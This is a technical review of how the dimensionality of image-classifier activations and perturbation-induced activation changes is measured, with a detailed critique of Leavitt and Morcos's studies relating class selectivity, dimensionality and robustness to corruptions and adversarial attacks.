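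In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) fitted the exponent α to the layers of nine networks trained on ImageNet. α was below 1 in most intermediate layers of the convolutional networks and above 1 in most intermediate layers of the vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It was close to 1 in the deepest layers of all nine. They then trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations for a different set of photographs, and accuracy tended to be higher where α was closer to 1. This relationship was weaker in the earliest layers. Depth may explain part of it, because deeper layers usually suit a classifier better anyway.

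The theoretical case for α = 1 is also weaker for real networks, which have finitely many units. With infinitely many units, the eigenvalues must fall faster than 1/n for the total variance to stay finite and the representation to be smooth. As Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, a real layer has finite total variance whatever the value of α.

An exponent is only meaningful if the spectrum is close to a straight line over the fitted range. The eight-unit layer's spectrum isn't, since a line through its first and fourth eigenvalues gives an exponent of about 1.3, while a line through the fourth and eighth gives 4. Ghosh and colleagues' procedure also omits centring, so a large mean activation could inflate the first eigenvalue, although this matters less if the fit excludes the largest eigenvalues.

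### Curved sets and intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far describe how activations spread along straight directions. Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of variables needed to specify a point among the activations, which can be smaller if they lie on a curve or curved surface. Suppose the activations of a two-unit layer trace a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), as some property θ of the image goes through a full cycle. Both units have a variance of 1/2 and their covariance is zero, so the two principal components are equal, and the component count, effective rank and participation ratio are all 2. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because θ alone specifies a point on the circle. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of points on a sphere, which occupy three dimensions but need only a latitude and a longitude.

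The gap can be much larger. If 50 units compute cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 25θ and sin 25θ, their activations have 50 principal components of equal variance but lie on a single closed curve.

Researchers often estimate intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. It uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest, r₂. In a d-dimensional set with locally uniform density, the volume within distance r of a point grows as rᵈ. Once r₂ is known, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds some value μ is μ^(−d). Writing F(μ) for the share of points whose ratio is at most μ, this gives

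d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ

The density cancels out, so the typical ratio depends only on the dimension. Half the points should have a ratio above 2 on a line, above 1.41 on a surface, and above 1.07 in ten dimensions. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, plot −ln(1 − F(μ)) against ln μ, and take the slope of the best line through the origin. They leave out the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can distort the fit. In a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme points, leaving them out changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

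TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) found that the intrinsic dimension of a trained network's layers was orders of magnitude below the number of units. It rose in the early layers and then fell, and its value in the last hidden layer predicted test accuracy. PCA didn't reproduce these results, so Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the activations lie on low-dimensional but not necessarily flat surfaces.

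Intrinsic dimension can also be larger than the participation ratio. For CIFAR-10 photographs of cats, Salvatore and colleagues found a participation ratio of 10 and a TwoNN estimate of 21. This can happen in a long, thin ellipse, where nearly all the variance lies along one axis but every small patch is two-dimensional. Hadfield gives the example of a cloud of 1,000 points in a plane, with a TwoNN estimate of 1.94 and a participation ratio, computed from singular values, of 1.51.

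### Why TwoNN fails in high dimensions

TwoNN assumes that a point's two nearest neighbours are close enough for the data around them to look uniform. This becomes unrealistic as the dimension grows. If 5,000 points fill a cube evenly, a box that holds one point on average has sides 1.4% as long as the cube's in two dimensions, 43% in ten and 92% in 100. In 100 dimensions, then, even the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as everything else.

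At such distances, a ball around a point already reaches the edges or the thinner regions of the data. Expanding it captures fewer new points than the rᵈ rule predicts, which makes the dimension look lower. Halving the distance between neighbours takes 2ᵈ times as many points, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their high TwoNN values as lower bounds. For images that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier confidently assigned to one class, they found a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of 3,072 pixel values, but a TwoNN estimate of only about 500.

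At moderate dimensions, it is less clear whether TwoNN's estimates are too high or too low. Hadfield reports that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of synthetic data, while Facco and colleagues report overestimates for Gaussian data and for cubes with sharp boundaries. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes an alternative that also uses ratios of neighbour distances but calibrates its constants for the number of data points.

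Noise raises the TwoNN estimate. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 or 0.0002 in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose with larger samples because the neighbours became close enough for the noise to matter. They recommend estimating the dimension of random subsets of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes where the estimate stays constant. Noise this small would have almost no effect on the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues combine the two approaches by computing a corrected participation ratio within a small ball around each point. On noisy simulated data, this method recovered the true local dimension, which TwoNN substantially overestimated, but it requires repeated measurements to separate the signal from the noise.

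### The Hessian measure with the same name

Some papers use "effective dimensionality" for a property of a network's parameters. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, apply it to deep networks to measure how many directions in parameter space the training data determine. The calculation starts with the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. If its eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, …, then

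N_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant chosen by the researcher. A direction with an eigenvalue far above z adds almost 1, and one far below z adds almost nothing. The choice of z therefore acts as a soft threshold. If the eigenvalues of the eight-unit layer belonged to a Hessian instead, N_eff would be about 3.3 for z = 1 and 6.4 for z = 0.1.

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, find that this Hessian-based measure is lower in more robust models, but their result concerns the loss surface and isn't evidence about the dimensionality of activations. A network has one Hessian for all its parameters, whereas each layer has its own activation matrix. The two are closely related in the special case where a linear readout predicts a number from a layer's activations and the loss is half the mean squared error. The Hessian for the readout's weights is then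 the layer's uncentred covariance matrix. No such identity holds for the Hessian of a whole deep network. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) defines another quantity over parameters, using the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in its parameters.

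## Measuring the dimensionality of activation changes

A component count can also describe how a perturbation changes a layer's activations. Leavitt and Morcos apply the same calculation to the difference matrix, in which each row is the change in one input's activations. The resulting component count or fraction is the change dimensionality.

### From paired inputs to a count

The procedure has five steps:

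1. Take n clean inputs and make a perturbed copy of each.
2. Run both sets through the network in the same order and record the layer's d activations, which gives a clean and a perturbed activation matrix.
3. Subtract the perturbed matrix from the clean one, row by row.
4. Centre each column of the difference matrix.
5. Count components up to the threshold, as for an activation matrix.

Subtracting in the other order gives the same count, because it only reverses the sign of every change. But the network has to process both copies the same way. During training, many networks switch off random units or normalise activations using the current batch, and either would add changes that the perturbation didn't cause. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (Kirti and Zylberberg, 2026) avoided this by running its networks in evaluation mode, which turns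 these features off. Running the clean inputs twice is a simple check, since the difference matrix should then contain only zeros.

Suppose a perturbation raises the activation of unit A in the two-unit layer by 1 for two images, lowers it by 1 for the other two, and does not change unit B.

| Image | Clean (A, B) | Perturbed (A, B) | Clean minus perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 7 | 10, 7 | −1, 0 |
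| 2 | 7, 9 | 6, 9 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | −1, 0 |

The changes have a total variance of 1, all in unit A, so one component explains them.

### Why the pairs matter

If the perturbed rows slip by one place, so that image 1's clean row meets image 2's perturbed row and so on, the total variance of the differences rises from 1 to 51 and the 95% count rises to two. Most of that variance comes from the images being different from one another. In general, the covariance matrix of the differences is

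C_diff = C + C′ − K − Kᵀ

where C and C′ are the covariance matrices of the clean and perturbed activations and K holds the covariances between the two. With correct pairs and a small perturbation, K nearly cancels C and C′, which leaves only the changes. With random pairs K is close to zero, so C_diff is close to C + C′, or about 2C. The count then comes out close to the clean layer's own count, whatever the perturbation was.

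Pairing corrupted images with their clean originals can take some work. Tiny ImageNetC, the corrupted counterpart of Tiny ImageNet (a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet), contains different photographs from the ordinary test set, so Leavitt and Morcos had to get the clean originals from the benchmark's creators. If a researcher keeps the positions in a convolutional map separate, the positions must be matched too. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes subtracting activation maps in this way. A corruption that shifts the picture by a few pixels can then cause large changes at every position, even if the layer detects the same features.

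Subtracting the clean layer's component count from the perturbed layer's count does not measure the dimensionality of the activation changes. In the two-unit example, both layers need two components for 95% of the variance, so the counts differ by zero, although the changes need one component. The gap is larger if a perturbation halves every activation in the eight-unit layer. The clean and perturbed counts are then both six, so they again differ by zero, but the changes are half the clean activations and also need six components.

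When Leavitt and Morcos write of an "increase in dimensionality" from perturbations, they are comparing the dimensionality of the activation changes with that of the clean activations. These changes can have high dimensionality even if the perturbed activations have no higher dimensionality than the clean ones.

### From input changes to activation changes

For a small perturbation, calculus gives an approximate formula for each row of the difference matrix. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for input x. The Jacobian J(x) is a table with one row per unit and one column per input value, and each entry is the rate at which that unit's activation rises as that input value rises. If ηᵢ is the perturbation added to input xᵢ, then

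changeᵢ = f(xᵢ + ηᵢ) − f(xᵢ) ≈ J(xᵢ) ηᵢ

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use this approximation to design attacks on hidden layers. The Jacobian of a deep layer is the product of the Jacobians of the layers leading up to it. As *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) sets out, each of these is a weight matrix W multiplied by a diagonal matrix D, which holds the slope of each unit's nonlinear function at the given input:

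J(x) = D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

A ReLU has slope 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. The weights are the same for every image, so J depends on x only through which units are active.

In a ReLU network the approximation is exact as long as the perturbation doesn't switch any unit on or off. If a unit's weighted sum is −0.5 and the perturbation adds 1, the activation rises from 0 to 0.5, but the Jacobian predicts no change because the unit was initially inactive. *The Propagation Field* (2026) therefore treats the formula as a geometric explanation rather than an exact identity when perturbations are large. Even an invisible perturbation can be too large for the formula to be accurate. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) compared clean and attacked activations in networks trained on ImageNet. In the last layers of two of them, the cosine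 similarity fell to nearly 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The formula is more reliable in early layers than in deep ones.

The changes can vary from image to image because the perturbations differ, because the Jacobians differ, or both. The following cases separate these effects.

### Four cases

**Random noise through a linear layer.** A linear layer computes Wx + b, so its Jacobian is W for every input. If the noise in each pixel is independent and has variance σ², the changes are Wηᵢ and their covariance matrix is

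C_diff = σ² W Wᵀ

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) gives the general rule that noise with covariance Σ has covariance W Σ Wᵀ after a linear layer with weights W, and approximately J Σ Jᵀ after a nonlinear function with Jacobian J. The linear result is exact for any noise distribution. If two units have weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the input noise is independent with variance σ², the eigenvalues are 9σ² and σ², so the first component explains 90% of the variance. This calculation doesn't use the images, so the component count describes how much the units' weights overlap.

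The same layer's clean activations have covariance W Σ Wᵀ, where Σ is now the covariance of the images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a few smooth patterns account for most of the variance. The CIFAR-10 cat images that Salvatore and colleagues measured had a participation ratio of 10, while independent noise of equal variance in all 3,072 pixel values has a ratio of 3,072. We should therefore expect the changes that noise causes in an early layer to be higher-dimensional than the layer's clean activations, even if the noise is harmless.

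If every image receives the same perturbation η and the layer is linear with weight matrix W, every row of the difference matrix is Wη. The mean row is also Wη, so centring leaves a matrix of zeros. There is no variance to explain, so the count is zero, or strictly undefined, however large the shift.

A real attack can change a layer's activations in almost the same way for every image. Khrulkov and Oseledets computed a single pattern from 64 images that changed the predicted class of about 60% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, without changing any pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. A network's first convolutional layer is linear before its ReLU, so apart from clipping at black and white, the pattern changes that layer's pre-ReLU activations identically for every image. A matrix of these differences with one row per image would then have no variance across its rows.

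Centring also affects measurements of ordinary corruptions. In their workshop paper, Leavitt and Morcos used one level of brightness as the representative corruption for Tiny ImageNetC. Centring removes any shift that brightening causes in all images alike, so the count describes only the remaining variation. The result also depends on whether researchers analyse corruptions together. Kirti and Zylberberg stacked the changes from 55 corruptions (11 types at five severities) into one matrix. If each corruption caused its own fixed shift, the changes would have no variance when each corruption was analysed separately, but the stacked matrix could have up to 54 components. In their later paper, Leavitt and Morcos analysed each type and severity separately.

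**FGSM on a linear binary classifier.** Suppose a classifier computes the score wᵀx + b and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The gradient of the loss points along −w for images of class +1 and along w for the others, so FGSM adds

ηᵢ = −yᵢ ε sign(w)

where yᵢ is the correct class. Every perturbation is the same vector with a plus or a minus sign. Any linear layer before the score turns these into changes of ±ε W sign(w), which lie on one line and need one component.

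A change with only one component can flip nearly every label. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a classifier of this kind that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.25 at each of the 784 pixels is just as large, and with enough images its 95% count in pixel space is 745. It does much less damage because the effects of the individual pixel changes on the score mostly cancel.

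The number of classes also affects the measured dimensionality. If an attack on a ten-class linear classifier pushes each image from its correct class towards the runner-up, each pair of classes has one direction, up to sign. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so the changes could need as many as 45 components without the attack being more effective.

Even when every image receives the same perturbation, the activation changes can vary because the Jacobian depends on the input. Suppose the perturbation raises the weighted sums of four ReLU units by 1 each, but each image activates only one unit and leaves the others far below zero. If each unit is active for the same number of images, the changes after the ReLU are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Their covariance matrix has three eigenvalues of 1/4 and one of zero, so describing their variation takes three components. Before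 the ReLU, the change is (1, 1, 1, 1) for every image, so the number of components is zero and all the variation comes from the Jacobian.

The Jacobian J of a trained network varies across images. Each row of J is the gradient of one unit's activation with respect to the input, and Leavitt and Morcos found that the lengths of these gradients differ across images. With an attack such as PGD, the perturbations also differ across images, so high measured dimensionality could come from variation in either the Jacobian or the perturbations. Applying one fixed perturbation to every image shows how much variation the network contributes. Applying many random perturbations to a single image isolates the Jacobian at that image, because the activation changes then have covariance σ² J Jᵀ if the noise is small.

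### Size does not affect the count

Multiplying every activation change by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by 100, but each eigenvalue's share of the variance stays the same, and so does the measured dimensionality. Researchers therefore can't use the dimensionality of the changes alone to determine whether a perturbation disrupts a layer or barely affects it.

In a real network, a stronger perturbation can still change the number of components needed to describe the activation changes, because it switches more units on or off. Mikriukov and colleagues found that iterative attacks, which caused larger changes, needed more components than an adversarial patch, a sticker-like pattern placed on the image. Size alone can't explain this difference. It could also arise because an iterative attack computes a new perturbation for each image, while the patch looks much the same on all of them.

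The relative sizes of the changes do matter. An image whose activations change ten times as much as another's contributes about 100 times as much to the variance, so a few badly disrupted images can determine the count. Small changes can also raise the count if they reach many units. Suppose that in a layer with 512 units, one direction of change has a variance of 1 and the other 511 each have a variance of 0.001, so their standard deviations are about 3% as large. Reaching 95% of the variance then takes 437 directions, compared with one without the small changes. The participation ratio rises only from 1 to 2.3.

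*Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) notes a similar problem, in which noise makes a low-dimensional set of image transformations appear to have full rank. It keeps only the leading components, with the cutoff set by the effective rank. The problem is worst when a fixed perturbation causes identical changes. Centring should reduce these to zero, but rounding errors can remain, and the measured dimensionality may be that of the errors. A researcher should check that the centred matrix contains real variation before counting its components.

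### Components are not affected units

A smaller change dimensionality doesn't necessarily mean that a perturbation affects fewer units, although Leavitt and Morcos interpret it that way. Two sets of changes in a four-unit layer provide a counterexample.

| Changes, all equally common | Units changed per image | Eigenvalues | 95% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
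| 1 or −1 in a single unit, spread equally over the four units | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |

Moving all the units together gives a lower count than moving one unit at a time, which gives the highest count possible because the changes in different units are uncorrelated. This requires the changes to go in both directions. If they only went up, the count would be three, as in the ReLU example.

PCA depends on the distances between points, not on which axes belong to which units, so the number of principal components doesn't show how many units change. For example, changes of (2, 0, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0, 0) have the same eigenspectrum as changes of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1), although they involve one unit instead of four. If the count is k, the changes in at least k units must vary across the dataset, but the count doesn't show how many units change for any one image. A low count also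 sets no useful upper limit on the number of units involved.

It is easy to measure the number of affected units directly. A researcher can count the units whose change exceeds a stated tolerance for each image, then average over images. To avoid choosing a tolerance, one can apply the participation-ratio formula to the squared changes within each image:

affected units = (Σⱼ δⱼ²)² / Σⱼ δⱼ⁴

where δⱼ is the change in unit j. This gives 4 for changes of (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for changes in a single unit.

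### Useful controls

A random control perturbation of the same size as an attack shows whether a high dimension count is specific to the attack or would arise from any perturbation of that size. For FGSM, the control adds or subtracts ε at random at each pixel. For PGD, it can keep the size of the attack's change at each pixel but randomise its sign. Goodfellow and colleagues used random ±ε noise as a control for adversarial training. Networks trained on the noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, while a network trained on FGSM attacks misclassified 17.9%.

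Matching the size of input changes is especially important when comparing attacks with corruptions. For their dimensionality measurements, Leavitt and Morcos used a PGD attack that could change each input value by at most 0.004. Severe corruptions usually change pixels by far more. If attacks and corruptions produce activation changes of different dimensionality, the cause could be the size or structure of the input changes, as well as the attack's targeting of the network. Input changes of the same size can still produce activation changes of different sizes, so studies need to report both.

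**The change norm.** The size of the activation changes is simple to report alongside the count. Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026), in *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, who study perturbations inside object detectors, use the relative size

‖Δ‖ / ‖A‖

where Δ is the difference matrix before centring, A is the clean activation matrix, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the two-unit example this is about 12%. If we centre the clean activations first, it is 22%, so the choice should be stated.

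**The uncentred mean shift.** Centring removes the average change, which may be most of the perturbation's effect. The mean squared length of the changes splits exactly into two parts:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖changeᵢ‖² = ‖mean change‖² + total variance

The component count describes only the variance. Reporting the share that belongs to the mean change shows how much the count leaves out.

| Perturbation | 95% count | Share in the mean change |
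|---|---|---|
| Random noise, linear layer | Depends on the weights | About 0% |
| Fixed perturbation, linear layer | 0 | 100% |
| FGSM, linear classifier, equal class sizes | 1 | 0% |
| Fixed perturbation, four-unit ReLU layer | 3 | 25% |

The same issue arises in research on steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers pairs of activations that all differ by the same vector. The mean of the differences recovers that vector exactly, whereas PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most, which can differ from that vector's direction.

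**Overlap with the clean components.** Two perturbations can have the same count but move activations in different directions. Benelmostafa and Baroud measure the share of the squared change that lies outside the leading clean components:

1 − ‖ΔV‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The columns of V are the leading components of the clean activations, and their number is 20% of the number of channels. Changes with no preferred direction would score about 80%, so the baseline for comparison is 80% rather than zero. In the two-unit example, a change in unit A alone lies half along the first clean component and half outside it. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses a similar calculation on pixels to find the share of an attack along each principal component of the training images.

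The leading clean components don't always determine the class, so overlap with class-related directions is also informative. Kirti and Zylberberg measured this overlap and the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance in activation changes, using networks that classify images of blood cells. They compared a baseline with networks trained to keep other variation out of the directions that carry class information. These networks were more accurate than the baseline on corrupted images (61.0% versus 57.9%), yet their changes needed 33 components to reach 90% of the variance, while the baseline's needed 11. Both counts are probably too low because the calculation included only the top 50 of 512 components.

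The overlap between activation changes and class-related directions helps explain why higher dimensionality went with better accuracy. In the baseline networks, 61.0% of the squared change lay in the class-related directions, compared with 16.3% in the trained networks. If the changes had no preferred direction, the share would be only about 1.6%, because there are at most eight class-related directions, one per class. Kirti and Zylberberg then removed the ten leading directions of change, estimated from separate images. This raised the trained networks' accuracy on corrupted images from 60.9% to 69.3% but lowered the baseline networks' accuracy, as we would expect if the baseline's changes shared directions with the class information.

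## Experiments linking class selectivity, dimensionality and robustness

In their main study, posted in 2020 and revised in 2021, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to have higher or lower class selectivity and tested how well each one withstood corruptions and attacks. To look for an explanation of the results, they then measured the component fraction of clean activations and the change dimensionality in each layer. They didn't set the dimensionality of any layer directly.

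### The selectivity index

The method comes from an earlier paper. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, average each unit's activation over its map, after the ReLU, and then over all the images in a class. The selectivity index compares the class with the highest mean to the rest:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean activation for the other classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 6 for ships and 2 for everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean for every class, including a dead unit, and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

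A unit with a low index can still carry information about the class. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that responds equally to all the animals and never to a vehicle separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is only 0.29. Adding a positive constant to a unit's activations also lowers the index. Class means of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5, while 11 and 9 give 0.1, although the unit's variance is the same.

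### Controlling selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos control selectivity by adding a term, called a regularizer, to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity)

Training lowers the loss, so a positive α pushes selectivity up and a negative α pushes it down. The mean is taken first over the units in each layer and then over layers, so the wide later layers don't dominate it. The output layer is excluded because each of its units has to favour one class. During training, the index is computed from the current batch of images. A Tiny ImageNet batch has 4,096 images across 200 classes, or about 20 per class, so the class means are rough estimates.

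A network could satisfy the regularizer without losing any selectivity, by rotating its activations so that the class-selective directions no longer line up with single units. Such a rotation would not change the eigenspectrum or any of the component counts. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways in the earlier paper. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotation. Networks with reduced selectivity differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, a gap that a pure rotation would not have produced and that grew as the regularizer got stronger.

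In the second check, they searched for the rotation of each layer that maximized its selectivity. This upper limit also fell as α became more negative, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, the regularizer had therefore removed selectivity rather than moved it into combinations of units. The calculation also shifts each rotated column so that its minimum is zero, which cancels any added constant, so the network hadn't lowered selectivity only by raising its units' baseline activations.

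The regularizer also changed accuracy on clean images. In ResNet18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, α = −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, mean selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was statistically the same as without the regularizer. Accuracy fell when α was more negative than about −3.5. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

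In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, however, lower selectivity never improved clean accuracy. The network could lose more than half its selectivity with no measurable drop in accuracy, and losing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

### Corruptions and attacks

For the robustness study, Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. At each value of α, they trained 20 copies each of ResNet18 and ResNet20 and five of the larger ResNet50, all starting from different random weights.

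Lower selectivity made the networks better at classifying corrupted images. In ResNet18, mean accuracy over all corruptions and severities rose from 13.5% to 17%. Better clean accuracy can explain only a small part of this gain. The largest clean gain in the earlier paper, for the same design and dataset, was about 2 points, and a proportional gain on corrupted images would have raised accuracy from 13.5% to about 14%. Lower selectivity also improved accuracy on CIFAR10C, where differences in clean accuracy favor the low-selectivity networks even less.

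Networks with increased class selectivity did worse on corrupted images. This part of the result is harder to interpret because they also did worse on clean images.

Under adversarial attack the order reversed, and low-selectivity networks lost more accuracy than high-selectivity networks to both FGSM and PGD. One sentence in the paper's results section states the opposite, but it conflicts with the graphs and the conclusion and is probably a mistake. Clean accuracy can't explain the result, since the low-selectivity networks had higher clean accuracy. If anything, this makes the difference look smaller than it is.

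The same change in training made the networks more robust to average-case perturbations and less robust to worst-case ones. Dimensionality, like any property that rises or falls steadily with selectivity in these networks, will therefore correlate positively with one kind of robustness and negatively with the other.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because a standard classifier gets them wrong. Selectivity made no difference on these images. They are hard because of what they show, such as unusual backgrounds or viewpoints, so the benefit of low selectivity may be limited to corruptions like noise and blur.

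### How strong the attacks were

The PGD attack had a stated limit of 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its 40 steps of 0.0001 add up to only 0.004, about a sixteenth of that limit.

Two details of the implementation could change this figure. Many programs standardise pixel values before they reach the network, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of roughly 0.25. If the step size applied to standardised values, the actual change to each pixel was even smaller, about a quarter of a brightness level. If each attack began from a random point within the 16/255 limit, the total change could have been much larger, but all except the last 0.004 of it would have been random.

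Even that small part would matter more than the random part, because random changes mostly cancel. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 pixel values. In a weighted sum of all of them, with weights of equal size, a coordinated change of 0.004 in each value shifts the sum about 12 times as much as a random start within 16/255 typically does.

The PGD results therefore describe how networks respond to extremely small changes. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255, which allows changes almost eight times as large. Networks not trained on attacks usually lose nearly all their accuracy at that strength. The high-selectivity networks might then have no measurable advantage, and their resistance to the weaker attack wouldn't make them robust in the ordinary sense.

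FGSM takes its full ε in a single step, so the arithmetic about step sizes doesn't apply to it. Its agreement with PGD is some evidence that the result doesn't come from one badly chosen setting, though a single step is a crude way to search for adversarial examples in a deep network.

Gradient masking could also have produced the result, if high selectivity made a network's gradients less useful to an attacker. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with transfer attacks, using networks trained without the regularizer to generate perturbed images and then testing the regularized networks on them. High-selectivity networks still did better than low-selectivity ones when the perturbations were strong, so masking doesn't fully account for the difference.

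This test is limited because transferred attacks work best on networks that resemble the one that produced them, and the regularizer makes networks less like ordinary ones. A high-selectivity network might resist a transferred attack only because it differs from the source network. Running a gradient-free search such as Square Attack on each network separately would avoid this problem.

### Dimensionality layer by layer

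The low-selectivity networks had higher dimensionality on clean images, measured by component fractions at the 95% threshold. In ResNet18, this was true only up to about the ninth layer.

Lower selectivity was also associated with higher change dimensionality. The increase was largest in early layers and under attack, and in those layers attacked images produced higher-dimensional changes than corrupted images. The workshop paper that preceded this study, which used a 90% threshold, also found that lowering selectivity raised the dimensionality of the changes for both kinds of perturbation, and by more for attacks.

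The pattern also held at cutoffs of 90% and 99%. Leavitt and Morcos replicated it with TwoNN, which makes it unlikely that the low-selectivity networks' activations lie on an equally low-dimensional but more sharply curved surface.

They see both effects they had considered beforehand in these results. Spreading information over many units weakens the effect of a corruption, but it also gives an attacker more units to perturb. However, this explanation concerns the number of units involved, which the component count doesn't measure.

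The higher-dimensional changes under attack could also come from the size or texture of the perturbations rather than their targeting. The study's noise corruptions partly test this. Noise is fine-grained, like a PGD perturbation, so if it produces changes of similarly high dimensionality, texture explains more of the difference than targeting does.

### Gradients

The input-output Jacobian was also larger in low-selectivity networks, so a small perturbation of a given size could shift their outputs further.

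This result is closely related to the attack results. For a small enough ε, the most that an attack under an L∞ limit can raise the loss is approximately

ε · Σⱼ |∂L/∂xⱼ|

where the sum runs over all the pixel values and is called the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If one network's gradients are twice as large as another's, an attacker needs only half the ε to do the same damage. At a limit of 0.004, this approximation is probably quite good. The PGD experiment and the Jacobian may then be two measurements of the same thing, and their agreement adds less support than two independent tests would.

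Leavitt and Morcos also computed the gradient of each unit's activation with respect to the pixels of each image, and measured how much the length of that gradient varied. It varied more in high-selectivity networks, both across images and across units. They concluded that units take part more consistently in low-selectivity networks, and that this gives an attacker a larger "attack surface".

Consistency could help an attacker. Suppose a unit in one network has a gradient of length 1 for every image, while a unit in another has a gradient of length 10 for one image in ten and zero for the rest. The average length is 1 in both cases, but a small perturbation can move the first unit on any image and the second on only a tenth of them.

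Real high-selectivity units are less extreme than this. In the earlier paper, Leavitt and Morcos found that at α = 0.7 most units still responded to at least 80% of images, although accuracy had already dropped. But a convolutional map counts as responding if it is active at any position, so it can respond to an image while most of its positions are inactive.

Uneven gradients could also have directly lowered the change dimensionality of high-selectivity networks by making a few images dominate the variance. If 20 images accounted for all the variance, the difference matrix would have at most 20 components, however varied the changes were across the other images. Scaling each row of the difference matrix to the same length before PCA would remove this effect and show whether activations in high-selectivity networks really change in fewer directions.

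### Why the study doesn't isolate dimensionality

The experiment gives good evidence that changing selectivity changes robustness, because Leavitt and Morcos set α themselves, kept the design and the data the same, and repeated each setting with different random weights. Dimensionality also changed with selectivity, but they only measured it and did not set it directly. Clean accuracy, the size of the Jacobian and the variability of the gradients changed too, and any of them might have affected robustness.

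The size of the Jacobian is the most serious alternative explanation for the attack results. Larger gradients make a network more vulnerable to small attacks, regardless of how many components its activations have. For example, doubling the weights before the output layer doubles the gradients of the layers that follow but leaves each component's share of the variance unchanged. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing networks that have equally large Jacobians but different component fractions, or by adjusting ε for each network so that the attacks have the same first-order effect.

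A lower selectivity index may also raise the component count almost automatically. A layer's variance is the sum of the variance between class means and the variance among images of the same class. With ten classes, the class means can spread along at most nine directions. Suppose a layer of 64 units has a within-class variance of 1 in every direction, and differences between the class means add 100 in each of nine directions. Then 16 components are needed to explain 95% of the variance. If training against selectivity cuts the between-class variance to a tenth, the count rises to 57, even though the within-class variance is unchanged.

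This argument is weaker for ResNet18 because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, whose means could vary in every direction of a 64-unit layer, and because early layers usually separate the classes only weakly. Subtracting each class's mean from its rows before PCA would resolve the question. If low-selectivity networks still have more components, the extra directions come from variation within classes.

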